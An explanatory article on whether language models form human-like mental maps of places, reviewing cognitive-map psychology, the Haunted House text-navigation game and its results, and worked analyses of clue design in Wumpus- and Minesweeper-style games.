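# Do language models build mental models of places as people do? Tests with text-based navigation games

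## Mental models of places and why they are tested through text

In a text-based navigation game, the player moves through a place without seeing it. The player types a move, reads a short message, and has to work out from a series of such messages where the rooms, objects and dangers are. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given such games and puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether the models keep track of a place in anything like the way people do. *Haunted House* (2025), by Puppart, Paltmann and Aru, uses a game in which the player tries to escape from a nine-room house with a ghost in it.

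The psychology behind the games is a good deal older. A mental model is an internal representation of a situation that its holder can use to answer new questions about the situation and to predict what an action will do. Someone with a mental model of a kitchen can work out whether the fridge door would hit the table, even if the question has never come up before. ("Model" does double duty in this field: a language model is a program, and a mental model is something the program may or may not have.)

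A cognitive map is a mental model of a place. It records where things are relative to one another, regardless of the route by which someone learned them. The term goes back to the American psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", which drew on experiments with mazes. In one experiment, rats learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened new ones leading in different directions, and the rats most often chose one that ran close to where the food had been. A memory of the old turns would not explain that choice. Philosophers and psychologists usually read the article as Tolman's break with behaviourism, the programme of explaining behaviour without inner representations. In *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*, Delmore argues that this reading projects later psychology onto the text. The modern use of the term does not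 depend on which reading is correct.

### Routes, layouts and what readers build

Suppose you walk one block north, one block east and one block south. Route knowledge is knowing that sequence of turns, which you can repeat to get there again or reverse to get home in three blocks. Survey knowledge is knowing the layout as seen from above. With it, you know that your starting point is one block to the west, so you can get home in one block if there is a street in that direction.

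*Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions* (Taylor and Tversky, 1992) cites earlier work in which people who had walked through an environment were better at judging distances along the route, while people who had studied a map were better at judging straight-line distances. Taylor and Tversky wanted to know what happens when people only read about a place.

They invented four places (a resort area, a small town, a zoo and a convention centre) with 11 to 15 landmarks each, and wrote two descriptions of each place. The survey description gave a view from above and used compass directions. The route description gave a tour, addressed to "you", and used left and right. In the survey text, the town's gas station stands at the northwest corner of River Highway and Mountain Road. In the route text, you drive east along the highway, turn left onto Mountain Road and see the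 gas station on your immediate left. Both texts give the same location, but the reader has to infer this. After the left turn you face north, so your left is west.

In the first experiment, 30 students each read four descriptions, two of each kind, without taking notes or drawing. After each one, they judged 28 statements true or false while a computer timed them. Some statements came word for word from the text. Others required an inference and were written in either style. A student who had read only the bird's-eye description of the town might therefore have to judge whether a driver going from the Town Hall to the gas station passes Maple Street on the right. Then the students drew the place from memory.

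Readers were equally fast and accurate on inferences in the style they had read and in the other style. If they had stored only the text, or a picture from the text's own vantage point, they should have done worse on inferences in the other style. They were faster on sentences they had already read, so they evidently also remembered some of the wording. Their maps were good, with an average of 0.68 errors after a survey text and 1.31 after a route text, out of a possible 12.5.

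This null result surprised Taylor and Tversky enough that they repeated the test three times. The experiments showed a couple of isolated differences, in opposite directions. In the third experiment, 14 students studied a map, and their answers were much like those of the readers. In the fourth, 68 students each read a single description without knowing that they would have to draw anything, and the result was the same. Taylor and Tversky compare what the readers had built to an architect's scale model of a town, which can be viewed from many sides. They call it a mental model rather than an "image" because an image has a point of view.

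The descriptions were easy to follow, though. A careful reader could place every landmark, and each new location was linked to one already mentioned. Taylor and Tversky point to earlier studies in which readers of ambiguous or badly organised descriptions failed to form an adequate model. Their own questions covered only coarse relations such as "north of" or "on your left", not distances. So people can build a usable map from text alone if the text is clear and well organised. This is harder in a game that gives clues one at a time, in an order that depends on the player's route.

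### How good a human map is

*Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's mental model of a place is a correct map, or at least a consistent one, with every object in exactly one place. Participants in virtual-reality headsets walked through a hedge maze 11 metres on a side that contained eight objects. For 20 of the 39 participants, the maze also contained two invisible "wormholes", which made a correct flat map of it impossible. Anyone who walked through one came out in a different part of the maze, 6 or 10 metres away and turned by 90 degrees, with no visible jump. The experimenters trained everyone to walk from a home position to each object along paths without wormholes, so all participants had the information they needed to place the objects correctly.

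Half of each group then found their way between objects inside the corridors. The wormhole group made no errors and took the wormhole route on 84% of the trials where it was shorter. The other half walked to one object, saw the maze vanish, and had to walk straight to where they remembered another. Their average direction was off by about 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and by 37 degrees in the wormhole maze, where it shifted towards the spot where the object would have been if reached through the wormhole. A complete shift would have been 45 degrees. In a second experiment with 11 people, the shift was 42 degrees, and in about two thirds of cases the participants' directions put two neighbouring objects in the wrong order.

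Nobody in the first experiment reported anything odd about the maze, and only one person did in the second. Warren and colleagues suggest this is because walkers keep a running estimate of distance and turns, and reset it when they recognise a landmark. When a walker meets the cactus again, the reset would fix their position as "at the cactus" and erase the evidence that the cactus has moved.

From this they conclude that people don't have a map in the strict sense, and propose instead a cognitive graph, a network of places joined by paths, with rough lengths and angles but no common coordinate system to make them consistent. Others dispute that conclusion. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, took the same data, represented the maze as such a graph, and used an algorithm to find the positions on a flat plane that best fit the local distances and angles. The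 resulting map is wrong about the maze but obeys ordinary geometry, and it predicted people's shortcuts as well as the graph did. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, also favour a map. Half of their 64 participants walked through two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre, which is physically impossible. None of these participants mentioned the overlap, and they afterwards laid out two ordinary rooms side by side. When pointing from one remembered object to another, they were off by 45 degrees on average, against 17 degrees for people who had walked through possible rooms.

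Whichever account is right, people can have a wrong picture of a place and still get around in it without noticing. Even in the ordinary maze, a person's shortcuts varied in direction by about 28 degrees. That figure comes from the better navigators, since another 13 people never learned their maze well enough to take the test. A language model therefore doesn't need a flawless map to model places as people do.

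Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* covers an MIT study in which models gave accurate driving directions, although the city maps that the researchers recovered from them contained impossible structures. Good directions from an impossible map seem less strange in light of the wormhole maze, but the parallel is limited because that maze really was impossible, while the models' maps were of a real city. In the ordinary maze, people's directions were noisy but about right on average.

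### Language models, and players made out of them

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. In a language-model agent, software called the harness repeatedly gives the model an observation, carries out the action the model writes, and returns the result. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (2025) describes tests of such agents in a simulated house, where they discover everyday objects by interacting with them.

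The loop allows a second kind of test, active exploration, in which the model chooses each move, which determines what it learns next. In a passive test, the model reads a finished description and then answers questions, much as Taylor and Tversky's students did. This difference is central to Theory of Space, a benchmark from the Stanford AI Lab.

Yamada, Bao, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) remark in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* that it might seem counterintuitive for a program without sight or movement to understand spatial structure at all. The students also had only text about the town, but they could draw on some twenty years of walking around other towns to understand it.

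### What the player has not seen

In a navigation game, the program stores the full arrangement of rooms, objects and dangers (the hidden layout). Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, the player sees only what the current message reveals. This is called partial observability, and it means that a good player has to keep track of what might be true as well as what is true.

Four rooms are arranged in a square, and one of them contains a lamp. You start in the top left room and see no lamp, so it must be in one of the other three. You find a note on the floor: "The lamp is next door." Diagonal rooms don't count as next door, so the lamp is either top right or bottom left. If it was equally likely to be in any room at the start, each of these two now has a probability of one half. You step into the top right room and find no lamp, so you know it is in the bottom left room, although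 you have never been there.

The belief state is the set of layouts still possible at each point, with probabilities where needed. It shrank from three layouts to two, then to one. The last step requires both the note and the empty room, so a player who has forgotten the note cannot take it. A cognitive map in the ordinary sense would be a single layout, while a belief state can include several. Real players often fail to maintain the full belief state that the evidence supports, either because they have forgotten something or because they settled early on one layout.

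### Why text, and what it costs

On the project page for *Haunted house*, Puppart gives two reasons for choosing text over pictures. A model might misread a picture, and its mistakes would then reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning. A picture would also show players the layout, so they would not need to build one in their heads.

Both reasons are good, but text also causes problems, one of which is memory. A player has to keep track of every earlier message, so a loss that looks like bad reasoning may come from forgetting. According to PsyPost, researchers who had language models play Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game conducted mostly in words, found that errors about a character's position on the map became more common as the conversation grew longer. The memory load also differs between people and models. A person without notes has to remember the messages, whereas a model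 usually has the transcript in its input, at least until the harness cuts it.

The format of the input can also change a model's score, sometimes enormously. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Google's Gemini solved 80 to 86% of small mazes when the input stated which cells connect to which, but 16 to 34% when the mazes came in visual grid formats. A test in only one format could have supported either of two opposite conclusions about the same model. Ordinary words also carry associations. *SpatialText* (2026) reports a "bed-north hallucination", in which models rely on common spatial associations when they should be using the room described. A model with this habit would score better in a game set in a house with furniture in its usual places.

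Text games are also a limited test of human navigation, because people normally learn places by moving through them and seeing them. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen a maze without walking through it could find routes but were barely better than chance at taking new shortcuts. A text game removes both the walking and the seeing, so it measures only the part of human navigation that relies on reading.

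### Human-level and human-like

A player is human-level if it scores as well as people do on the same task under comparable conditions. It is human-like if it gets its score in a similar way, with similar strategies, errors and responses to change. For example, a program could win as often as people do by listing every possible layout of a house and crossing out the ones that each message excludes. It would be human-level but not human-like, because people don't play that way. A player that won half as often as people would not be human-level, but it would be human-like if it kept a rough map, mixed up two similar rooms on the way back and got careless after a long safe stretch, as people do.

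We can't tell these apart from the score alone, and the same is true when we compare language models. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes copies of GPT-2, a small and now very old model, that researchers trained in three ways to move around grids. They found two fundamentally different algorithms inside the copies. The copy that learned by predicting the steps of random walks developed something like a map.

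People also choose routes differently depending on the maze. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) followed the same participants through simple mazes and mazes with wormholes. A shortest-path rule best predicted their choices in the simple mazes. In the wormhole mazes, they tended to repeat turns that had worked before when looking for the same target. A model that repeats old successful turns might therefore look quite human in a hard maze but not in an easy one.

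## The Haunted House game: rules, players and results

In *Haunted House*, the player starts in a corner room of a nine-room house and has to find a key in another room and carry it back to the starting room, where the front door is. Entering the room with the ghost ends the game. Puppart, Paltmann and Aru tested 98 people and seven language models on the game and posted the results in February 2025. Just under a third of the people got out, while the models got out once in 140 attempts.

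The gap is too big to be bad luck. It is less clear what it shows about mental models, partly because some very simple strategies should do well in this game without much of a map.

### The rules

The rooms form a three-by-three grid and are labeled like spreadsheet cells, with letters for the columns from left to right and numbers for the rows from top to bottom. The player starts in C1, the top right room, and moves by naming the next room to enter. Each move must be to a horizontally or vertically adjacent room, so from C1 the player can go only to B1 or C2. Players know all this from the start. They also know that the key and the ghost are never in the same room, but not where either one is.

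Entering a new room may bring up a message. The README file that comes with the *Haunted House* code has five kinds:

- "There's a ghost nearby": the ghost is in one of the rooms next door.
- "There's a ghost and a key nearby": one room next door has the ghost in it and another has the key.
- "You found the key".
- "Game over": the player has walked into the ghost's room.
- "Other": any further message, which the player has to keep in mind.

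The game shows no message when a player is next to the key but not the ghost, or next to neither. Silence therefore means that the neighbouring rooms are safe, but it gives no hint about the key. (This assumes that the ghost warning always appears, which the rules don't guarantee, but the game would make little sense otherwise.) A player who gets the plain ghost warning while still looking for the key can rule out all the neighbouring rooms, because the double message would have appeared if the key were next door as well.

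The README has no examples of the "Other" messages. Its rule that the ghost "doesn't move unless described otherwise" suggests that in some games the ghost moves and the player has to revise what they had worked out. But neither the README nor the paper's abstract specifies what event changes the house, or when. They also don't specify whether everyone played in the same house or the computer shuffled the key and the ghost each time. Both gaps make the results harder to interpret.

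### Who escaped

Puppart had planned to recruit at least 20 people, and Study 1 of *Haunted House* had 98, of whom 31 (31.6%) escaped. The seven models, which the researchers described as state of the art, made 140 attempts in total, or 20 each if the attempts were divided evenly. The only model to escape was Claude 3 Opus, released by Anthropic in March 2024, and it did so once.

The researchers also tried o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini set to its highest level of effort. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released it less than two weeks before the paper appeared, and they call their results with it preliminary. They report that it may have done better than the other seven models, but not as well as people. The abstract gives no figure for this.

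A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit these counts reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, includes a true rate p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. With n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that never escaped in 20 attempts, the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/20). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ 3.84/23.84, or about 16%. The table shows the other ranges, calculated the same way. Its second and third rows assume 20 attempts per model.

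| Players | Escapes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 31 of 98 | 31.6% | 23% to 41% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Each of the other six models | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| All seven models together | 1 of 140 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 4% |

The models of 2024 were worse than people at this game. The ranges for people and Claude 3 Opus barely overlap, and a player with a true escape rate of 31.6% would escape at most once in 20 attempts only about 0.5% of the time.

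The counts don't support a ranking of the models, though. A model that escaped 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so Claude 3 Opus may have been lucky. It's also unclear whether o3-mini-high did worse than people. If it had escaped once in ten attempts, for example, its true rate could be from 2% to 40%, which includes the human rate.

All these intervals treat the attempts as independent, like coin tosses. That is reasonable for 98 different people, but a language model given the same instructions 20 times may well make the same first move each time. If the house was also the same each time, and the ghost was behind the door the model opened first, the model lost all 20 games for the same reason, and the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

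### What simple strategies would score

The rules are simple enough that we can calculate how well various imaginary players would do. We use a plain version of the game in which nothing moves, turns are unlimited, and the starting room gives its clue like any other. The key and the ghost are in two different rooms out of the eight that aren't C1. That makes 8 × 7 = 56 arrangements, which we assume are equally likely.

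A player who ignores every message and picks a door at random each time would escape in about 23% of games. This figure is the chance of reaching the key before meeting the ghost, multiplied by the chance of then reaching C1 before meeting the ghost, averaged over the 56 arrangements.

A cautious player goes back whenever a room has a ghost warning and only tries new doors from rooms without one. This player does far better, escaping in 79% of games. About half of the losses happen on the first move, when C1 has a warning and the player has to choose blindly between B1 and C2. The others happen when the ghost is in the central room and the key is beyond it, because the player then gets a warning on both sides and is stuck. A perfect reasoner would combine the two warnings and find a way round, but would still face the blind choice at the start, and so escapes in only 88% of games.

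Escaping in the plain game is weak evidence of a cognitive map. The cautious player never works out where the ghost is. They only need to remember which rooms were quiet and how to get back to them, which is route knowledge rather than survey knowledge. Going home with the key is no harder, because the ghost doesn't move and the rooms on the way in are still safe. Pinning down the ghost's room makes a difference in only 5 of the 56 arrangements. The player doesn't need to picture the grid either, because the codes of adjacent rooms differ by one step in either the letter or the number. Someone who imagined row 1 at the bottom, as on a chessboard, would have the house upside down but could still play perfectly.

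People escaped 31.6% of the time, not much more often than the player who picks doors at random. The models did much worse than that player, who would have escaped about 32 times in 140 attempts. *Haunted House* describes many of the models' moves as random, but in an average plain house, random moves alone would have produced far more than one escape.

So the real game was probably harder than the plain one, or something else cut the models' attempts short. The event that changes the house might have caught nearly everyone. Or everyone may have played in one difficult house. A random player escapes 55% of the time when the key is next to the start and the ghost is in the far corner, but only 1.4% of the time when the ghost is in B1 and the key is just behind it in A1. In that second house, 140 random attempts would lead to about two escapes, and even a perfect reasoner would get out only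 half the time. This would fit both groups' scores rather well, though we are only guessing that they played in such a house. A third possibility is that the models often named rooms they couldn't reach, and the researchers counted this as a failure. Without knowing the layout and the stopping rules, we can't tell how far above chance the people were, or how far below the best possible score.

### The moves, and other ways to lose

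Study 2 of *Haunted House* compared the moves of 29 people with the models' moves. The models frequently made random and illogical moves, and people did so less often. This fits the idea that the models had no working picture of the house. However, the abstract doesn't include the rates or the criteria for judging a move illogical.

The definition matters, because different mistakes have different causes. A diagonal move breaks a rule that the player has misread or forgotten. Entering a room that two earlier warnings had together identified as the ghost's suggests that the player forgot the warnings or failed to combine them. Going back and forth between two quiet rooms wastes time but contradicts nothing. Some moves that look random are forced guesses, like the first move after a warning in C1. A player who has misremembered one message may move sensibly around the house they believe they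 are in, and only this player has a working mental model based on wrong information. Their moves will look illogical to anyone who can see the real house.

Newer text games give clearer examples of models losing for reasons other than a missing map. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 games with unfamiliar hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench* and had models play each one five or ten times. In one game, Haunted Inn, the player has to put guests in safe rooms. A model learned how to tell which rooms were safe but didn't plan ahead, so a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. In another game, the player chooses dishes for a king and learns his tastes from what he refuses. In one run, GPT-5 Mini, a small model, picked dishes by their position on the menu and ignored the refusals.

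The opposite mistake is to conclude too much. Claude Opus 5 played a game about combining ingredients to make gems, using software that rewrites the model's instructions after each game. After one combination failed, this set-up added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The equivalent in the Haunted House game would be to take a warning as proof that the ghost is behind one particular door when it could be behind either of two.

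In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. On average they completed less than 10% of the game, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, got about 75 of 350 points. They repeated actions that had already failed and dropped strategies partway through, even though they could look back at the conversation. Detailed instructions didn't help, so misunderstanding how to play was probably not the main problem. Gerrits attributes the failures to a limited ability to reflect on one's own thinking. That may be right, but a player who repeats failed actions may still know where things are in the game.

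People also struggle with spatial tasks presented only as text. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested people in eight languages on the same tasks as the models. The tasks have six levels, from single facts to drawing up a whole layout. In every language, people scored 0% on the fourth level, where the models' scores had also dropped sharply. The paper attributes this to working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. That would be a natural explanation for losses in the Haunted House game too, but it can't fully explain these scores, since people scored about 41% on the fifth level.

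A model can also win without understanding the layout of the house. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, James gave models a puzzle about a rotating room, with a harness that made them form and update hypotheses and kept a map for them to read at every step. None of the recent models worked out how the room behaved, but some got through it by luck. A model can easily get through a house with nine rooms by luck too.

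### Later models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the game on models from 2026. Claude 3 Opus and o3-mini are several generations old, so the figure of one escape in 140 describes the models of 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

Scores on other text games have risen quickly. Gerrits posted the Zork results in January 2026. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, almost finished the game in a separate Zork test on Affine Layer, a personal website. It couldn't finish because it had died once, which lost it 10 points and put the last item out of reach. The two tests used different set-ups, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a model that nearly finishes Zork is not stuck in the way Gerrits described. The same run would count as a failure under a rule like the one in *Haunted House*, where a single death ends the game.

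The closest to an up-to-date comparison with people is from Li and colleagues, whose games were new to everyone in October 2026. The top human player's best scores averaged 84.3 on their scale, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap in favour of people that Li and colleagues describe depends on using the top player, since the five best people averaged 75.1, below both models. Across every game played, not just the best one, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the top human player 53.5. These results don't show how the models would do against the ghost in the Haunted House game, but a gap as wide as the one from 2025 would now be surprising.

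Anyone rerunning the test would also have to decide what help the model gets. Claude Opus 5 had an average best score of 53.4 in these games when it kept nothing from one game to the next, and 74.5 with a harness called OpenCode, which let it keep files and run calculations. A model might do much better in *Haunted House* if it can save a map of the house between moves.

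## Designing clues that determine a hidden layout

A perfect player of a game like *Haunted House* would track the full belief state by crossing out, after each message, the layouts in which the game would have shown something different. They would then go to a room that has no ghost in any remaining layout. If they can't reach such a room, they have to risk meeting a ghost. When the remaining layouts are equally likely, the risk of entering a room is the share of those layouts that have a ghost there.

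A designer should work through the game this way before anyone else plays it, to find out whether the clues are enough to determine the layout of the house and what the best possible score is.

### Hunt the Wumpus and its descendants

Text games have given players clues about dangers in adjacent rooms since at least Hunt the Wumpus, which Gregory Yob wrote in 1973. The player hunts a monster through 20 caves, each with tunnels to three others, and can smell it from one cave away. The caves also contain bottomless pits, and giant bats that carry the player to a random cave.

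In the 1975 article *Hunt the Wumpus*, Yob explains that players were meant to approach the monster, back off, and come at it from another side. To Yob's knowledge, nobody ever did. The tunnels were also the same in every game so that a practised player could draw a permanent map, but Yob says this hope was not realised either. This is one designer's impression, not a study, but it suggests that players don't necessarily make an inference just because the clues allow it.

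The computer scientist Michael Genesereth turned the game into Wumpus world, which became a standard exercise in AI courses. *More Logical Agents*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual rules. A program starts in the corner of a 4×4 grid and must find a heap of gold and climb out where it started. It detects a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the Wumpus. It gains 1,000 points for getting out with the gold and loses 1,000 for dying.

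*Logical Worlds*, a page from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, shows the elimination on a small scale. The program has detected nothing in square [1,1] and a breeze in [2,1]. Three nearby squares, [1,2], [2,2] and [3,1], may each contain a pit, so there are 2³ = 8 possible layouts. A pit in [1,2] would have caused a breeze in [1,1], so the four layouts with a pit there are ruled out. The breeze in [2,1] must come from a pit in [2,2] or [3,1], which rules out the layout with no pits and leaves three.

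None of the three has a pit in [1,2], so the program can safely go there. Two of them have a pit in [2,2], so it can't tell whether that square has one. The textbook's word for the first kind of conclusion is entailment. What a player knows, K, entails a statement s if s is true in every layout that fits K. In symbols, M(K) ⊆ M(s), where M(K) is the set of layouts that fit K and M(s) is the set in which s is true. An entailed conclusion must be true if the clues and the rules are accurate.

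### A worked house

The same method works for a house with nine rooms. This one is invented, but its rules are those of *Haunted House*, and the starting room, C1, gives a clue like any other room. The player doesn't know where the ghost and the key are:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | | start and exit |
| 2 | | ghost | |
| 3 | key | | |

The player begins with the same 56 possible layouts as in the plain version of the game.

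The player gets no warning in C1. A ghost in B1 or C2 would have caused one, so the ghost must be in one of the other six rooms. The key can still be in any of seven, which leaves 6 × 7 = 42 layouts. Both doors are now safe, and the player picks B1.

In B1 the message is "There's a ghost nearby". The rooms next to B1 are A1, B2 and C1, and the ghost is never in C1, so it must be in A1 or B2. The message doesn't mention the key, so the key isn't in A1 or B2. It isn't in B1 either, or the player would have found it. That leaves five rooms for the key (A2, A3, B3, C2 and C3) and two for the ghost, or 10 layouts. The ghost is in A1 in half of these and in B2 in the other half, so entering either room carries a 50% chance of meeting it. The player can avoid this risk by going to C2, which is still safe.

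The player goes back through C1 to C2 and gets another plain ghost warning. The ghost must be next to both B1 and C2, and B2 is the only room that qualifies. Yob's players never tried this manoeuvre. The key isn't in C2 or next to it, which rules out C3 and leaves only A2, A3 and B3.

The player gets no message in C3, as expected, and goes on to B3, where each of the three remaining layouts would produce a different message. The player would find the key if it were in B3, and would get only a ghost warning if it were in A2. The actual message is "There's a ghost and a key nearby", so the key is in A3. The player fetches it and goes home the same way.

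The uncertainty at each step can also be measured in bits. When the possible layouts are equally likely, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm (log₂) of the number of layouts, so two layouts give one bit and each doubling adds another.

| Room entered | Message | Layouts left | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | None yet | 56 | 5.81 |
| C1 | Silence | 42 | 5.39 |
| B1 | Ghost nearby | 10 | 3.32 |
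| C2 | Ghost nearby | 3 | 1.58 |
| C3 | Silence | 3 | 1.58 |
| B3 | Ghost and key nearby | 1 | 0 |

The lack of a message in C1 ruled out 14 layouts, which gave the player 0.42 bits of information, because the game would have shown a warning in any of those 14. The lack of a message in C3 ruled out no layouts, because with the ghost in B2 there would be no message there wherever the key was, and the player already knew this. A message, or the lack of one, is informative only if the game would have responded differently in some layout that was still possible.

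Silence can be nearly as informative as a warning. If C2 had been silent, the ghost would have had to be in A1, leaving four possible layouts instead of three. A player who treats silence as "nothing happened" loses this information. The opposite mistake is to think that silence also rules out an adjacent key.

Bits measure uncertainty, not how hard a deduction is. The warning in B1 removed the most bits, but a player can easily use only part of it. A player who doesn't notice that it leaves out the word "key" still knows that the ghost is in A1 or B2 and will find it just as quickly, but will then have more rooms to search. The hardest step is probably the one in C2, because it depends on a message from two moves earlier.

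### Forced guesses

Some houses, unlike this one, can't be solved by reasoning alone. If the designer places the ghost at random, it is in B1 or C2 in two cases out of eight. C1 then has a warning, but the player can't tell which door is safer. Even if the message also mentions the key, the player knows only that one door leads to the key and the other to the ghost. The player therefore has to guess on the first move in a quarter of all houses. Even a perfect player loses half of those, or one house in eight, so the best possible score is 87.5%.

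Removing the clue from C1 wouldn't help. The first move would then be blind in every house, with the same one-in-eight risk.

In the other 42 layouts, a perfect player always gets out. B1 and C2 are safe to visit. If only B1 has a warning, the ghost is in A1. If only C2 has one, it's in C3, and if both do, it's in B2. If neither has a warning, A1, B2 and C3 are all safe, and their clues show which of the remaining rooms the ghost is in. The ghost also never blocks the player from reaching the key, because there is always a route around it between any two other rooms.

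The designer can therefore make the game fair by never putting the ghost next to the start. The table shows how this affects the scores of the three imaginary players from the plain version of the game: one who picks doors at random, a cautious one who turns back at every warning, and a perfect reasoner.

| Houses used | Random | Cautious | Perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 23% | 79% | 87.5% |
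| The 42 without a ghost next to the start | 27% | 88% | 100% |
| The 5 with the ghost in B2 and the key in A1, A2, A3, B3 or C3 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

A fair house isn't necessarily a good test of mental models, since the cautious player still wins 88% of the fair houses. The houses in the last row are more useful, because that player gets stuck between two warnings in all of them. The worked house is one of the five, and the hardest of them for the random player, who gets out once in 49 attempts.

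If a test used only these five houses, a player who noticed that the ghost is always in the middle would no longer need the clues. But mixing these houses with others and reporting their scores separately would show more than an overall escape rate does.

Solvability is a worse problem in Wumpus world. *More Logical Agents* estimates that about 21% of random layouts are "utterly unfair" because pits surround the gold. But most of these layouts are probably unfair because the gold is in a pit. This happens about a fifth of the time, since every square except the start has a one-in-five chance of being a pit.

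*LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a text version of this game, with 3×3 and 4×4 caves, at most one Wumpus and up to three pits. The starting room and both rooms next to it are safe, which removes the blind first move. However, the gold is out of reach in some caves, which the model can choose to exit. Only collecting the gold counts as a success, so correctly leaving an impossible cave counts as a failure, just as falling into a pit does, although it earns a better result on a separate points score.

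Claude 3.5 found the gold in 78% of its 150 caves, DeepSeek R1 in 74%, and the small GPT-4o mini in 44%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The gap between the first two is only six caves, too few to rank them. 78% might be close to the best possible score or well short of it, depending on how many of the caves had gold that a player could reach. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the designer either removes the impossible layouts or keeps them and publishes a perfect player's score.

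### What happened with Minesweeper

In Minesweeper, the player opens cells on a grid and tries to avoid hidden mines. An opened cell shows how many of the cells around it, including the diagonal ones, contain a mine. The reasoning is the same as in the haunted house, but earlier clues stay visible on the board. The player therefore has much less to remember, and a loss is more likely to come from bad reasoning or misreading the board.

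Li, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models*, tested three OpenAI models on 5×5 Minesweeper boards with four mines. They wrote the boards in a format that was unlikely to be in the training data, so that the models couldn't just recall similar games. Human players solved 89 of 100 boards. Two versions of GPT-3.5 solved none of the same 100, and GPT-4 solved none of the ten it was given. However, people played the ordinary graphical version, while the models played in text. People may have lost the other 11 boards because they made mistakes or because those boards can't be solved without a guess. Running a solver on each board would show which ones require guessing.

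The most useful part of the study is a separate test of whether GPT-3.5 could read the board. The better version named the contents of a given cell correctly 67% of the time when the board was laid out as a table, and 90% of the time when it was a list of coordinates and the prompt included an added example. In either format, it correctly counted the surrounding cells of a certain kind only about a third of the time. Li, Wang and Zhang consider this good enough for the game, but that seems generous, because Minesweeper is mostly about counting neighbours, and a player who miscounts two times out of three will lose however well they reason.

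GPT-4's problem was different, and it shows that a valid move is weak evidence of a valid inference. More than 80% of its moves were valid, but in the selection of explanations the researchers read, only 12% of those with the table and 26% of those with the coordinates had accurate and coherent logic.

By 2026, single inferences of this kind had become easy for the leading models. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave small puzzles to 521 people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the Minesweeper puzzles, the solver had to name a cell that must contain a mine or must be safe. Each puzzle had three to eight correct answers, and people and models could both solve them reliably. This doesn't prove that the models could chain many such inferences over a whole game.

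When a puzzle had several correct answers, people's choices varied more than the models' did. Wang and colleagues measured this spread on a scale from 0, where the solver always picks the same cell, to 1, where all correct cells are picked equally often. People scored 0.93 as a group on the Minesweeper puzzles. Over a hundred attempts per puzzle, Claude scored 0.54, Gemini 0.33 and GPT 0.21. This is another reason to test a model on 20 different haunted houses rather than on the same one 20 times.

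Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, chose their boards more carefully than the earlier studies did. They kept only 6×6 boards with six mines that a solver program could finish without guessing. They then compared two players that never guess. One opens provably safe cells at random, and the other prefers safe cells that are likely to reveal a large area. They used only the boards that the second player finished within the turn limit and the first didn't. This is much like choosing the houses in which the cautious player gets stuck, except that here the simple player fails by being too slow.

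Since every board is solvable, a perfect player would score 100%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 67.4% of 500 new boards after training that rewarded only complete solutions. It made a fatal error in 17% of games. Fatal errors include opening a mine, naming a cell off the board, and writing a move that the program couldn't read. After training that also gave half the reward for avoiding a fatal error until the turns ran out, the model solved 77.4% of boards and made a fatal error in 6% of games.

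The first version made most of its errors late in the game, which Arora and colleagues attribute to its reward. When time is running out and survival earns no reward, a risky move is better than a safe one that can't lead to a win. The same applies to a haunted-house game if a player who never gets out scores no better than one who meets the ghost. Some moves that look reckless would then be sensible, so researchers who count illogical moves should take the scoring into account.

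### Size and fresh layouts

A 3×3 house has only 56 layouts, few enough for a model to have seen them all if someone publishes a full set of solutions. A square house with n rooms on each side and the start in a corner has (n² − 1)(n² − 2) layouts, which gives 210 (7.7 bits) for a 4×4 house and 552 (9.1 bits) for a 5×5 house. The risk of dying on a blind first move is 1/(n² − 1), so it falls from 1 in 8 in a 3×3 house to 1 in 15 in a 4×4 house and 1 in 24 in a 5×5 house.

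A larger house also lets the designer increase the number of clues a player must combine, or the time between them. Finding that the same model does well in small houses and fails in large ones is more informative than a single score. But larger houses need their own checks, because a perfect player's score on the 3×3 grid doesn't carry over to a 5×5 grid, and certainly not to one with two ghosts.

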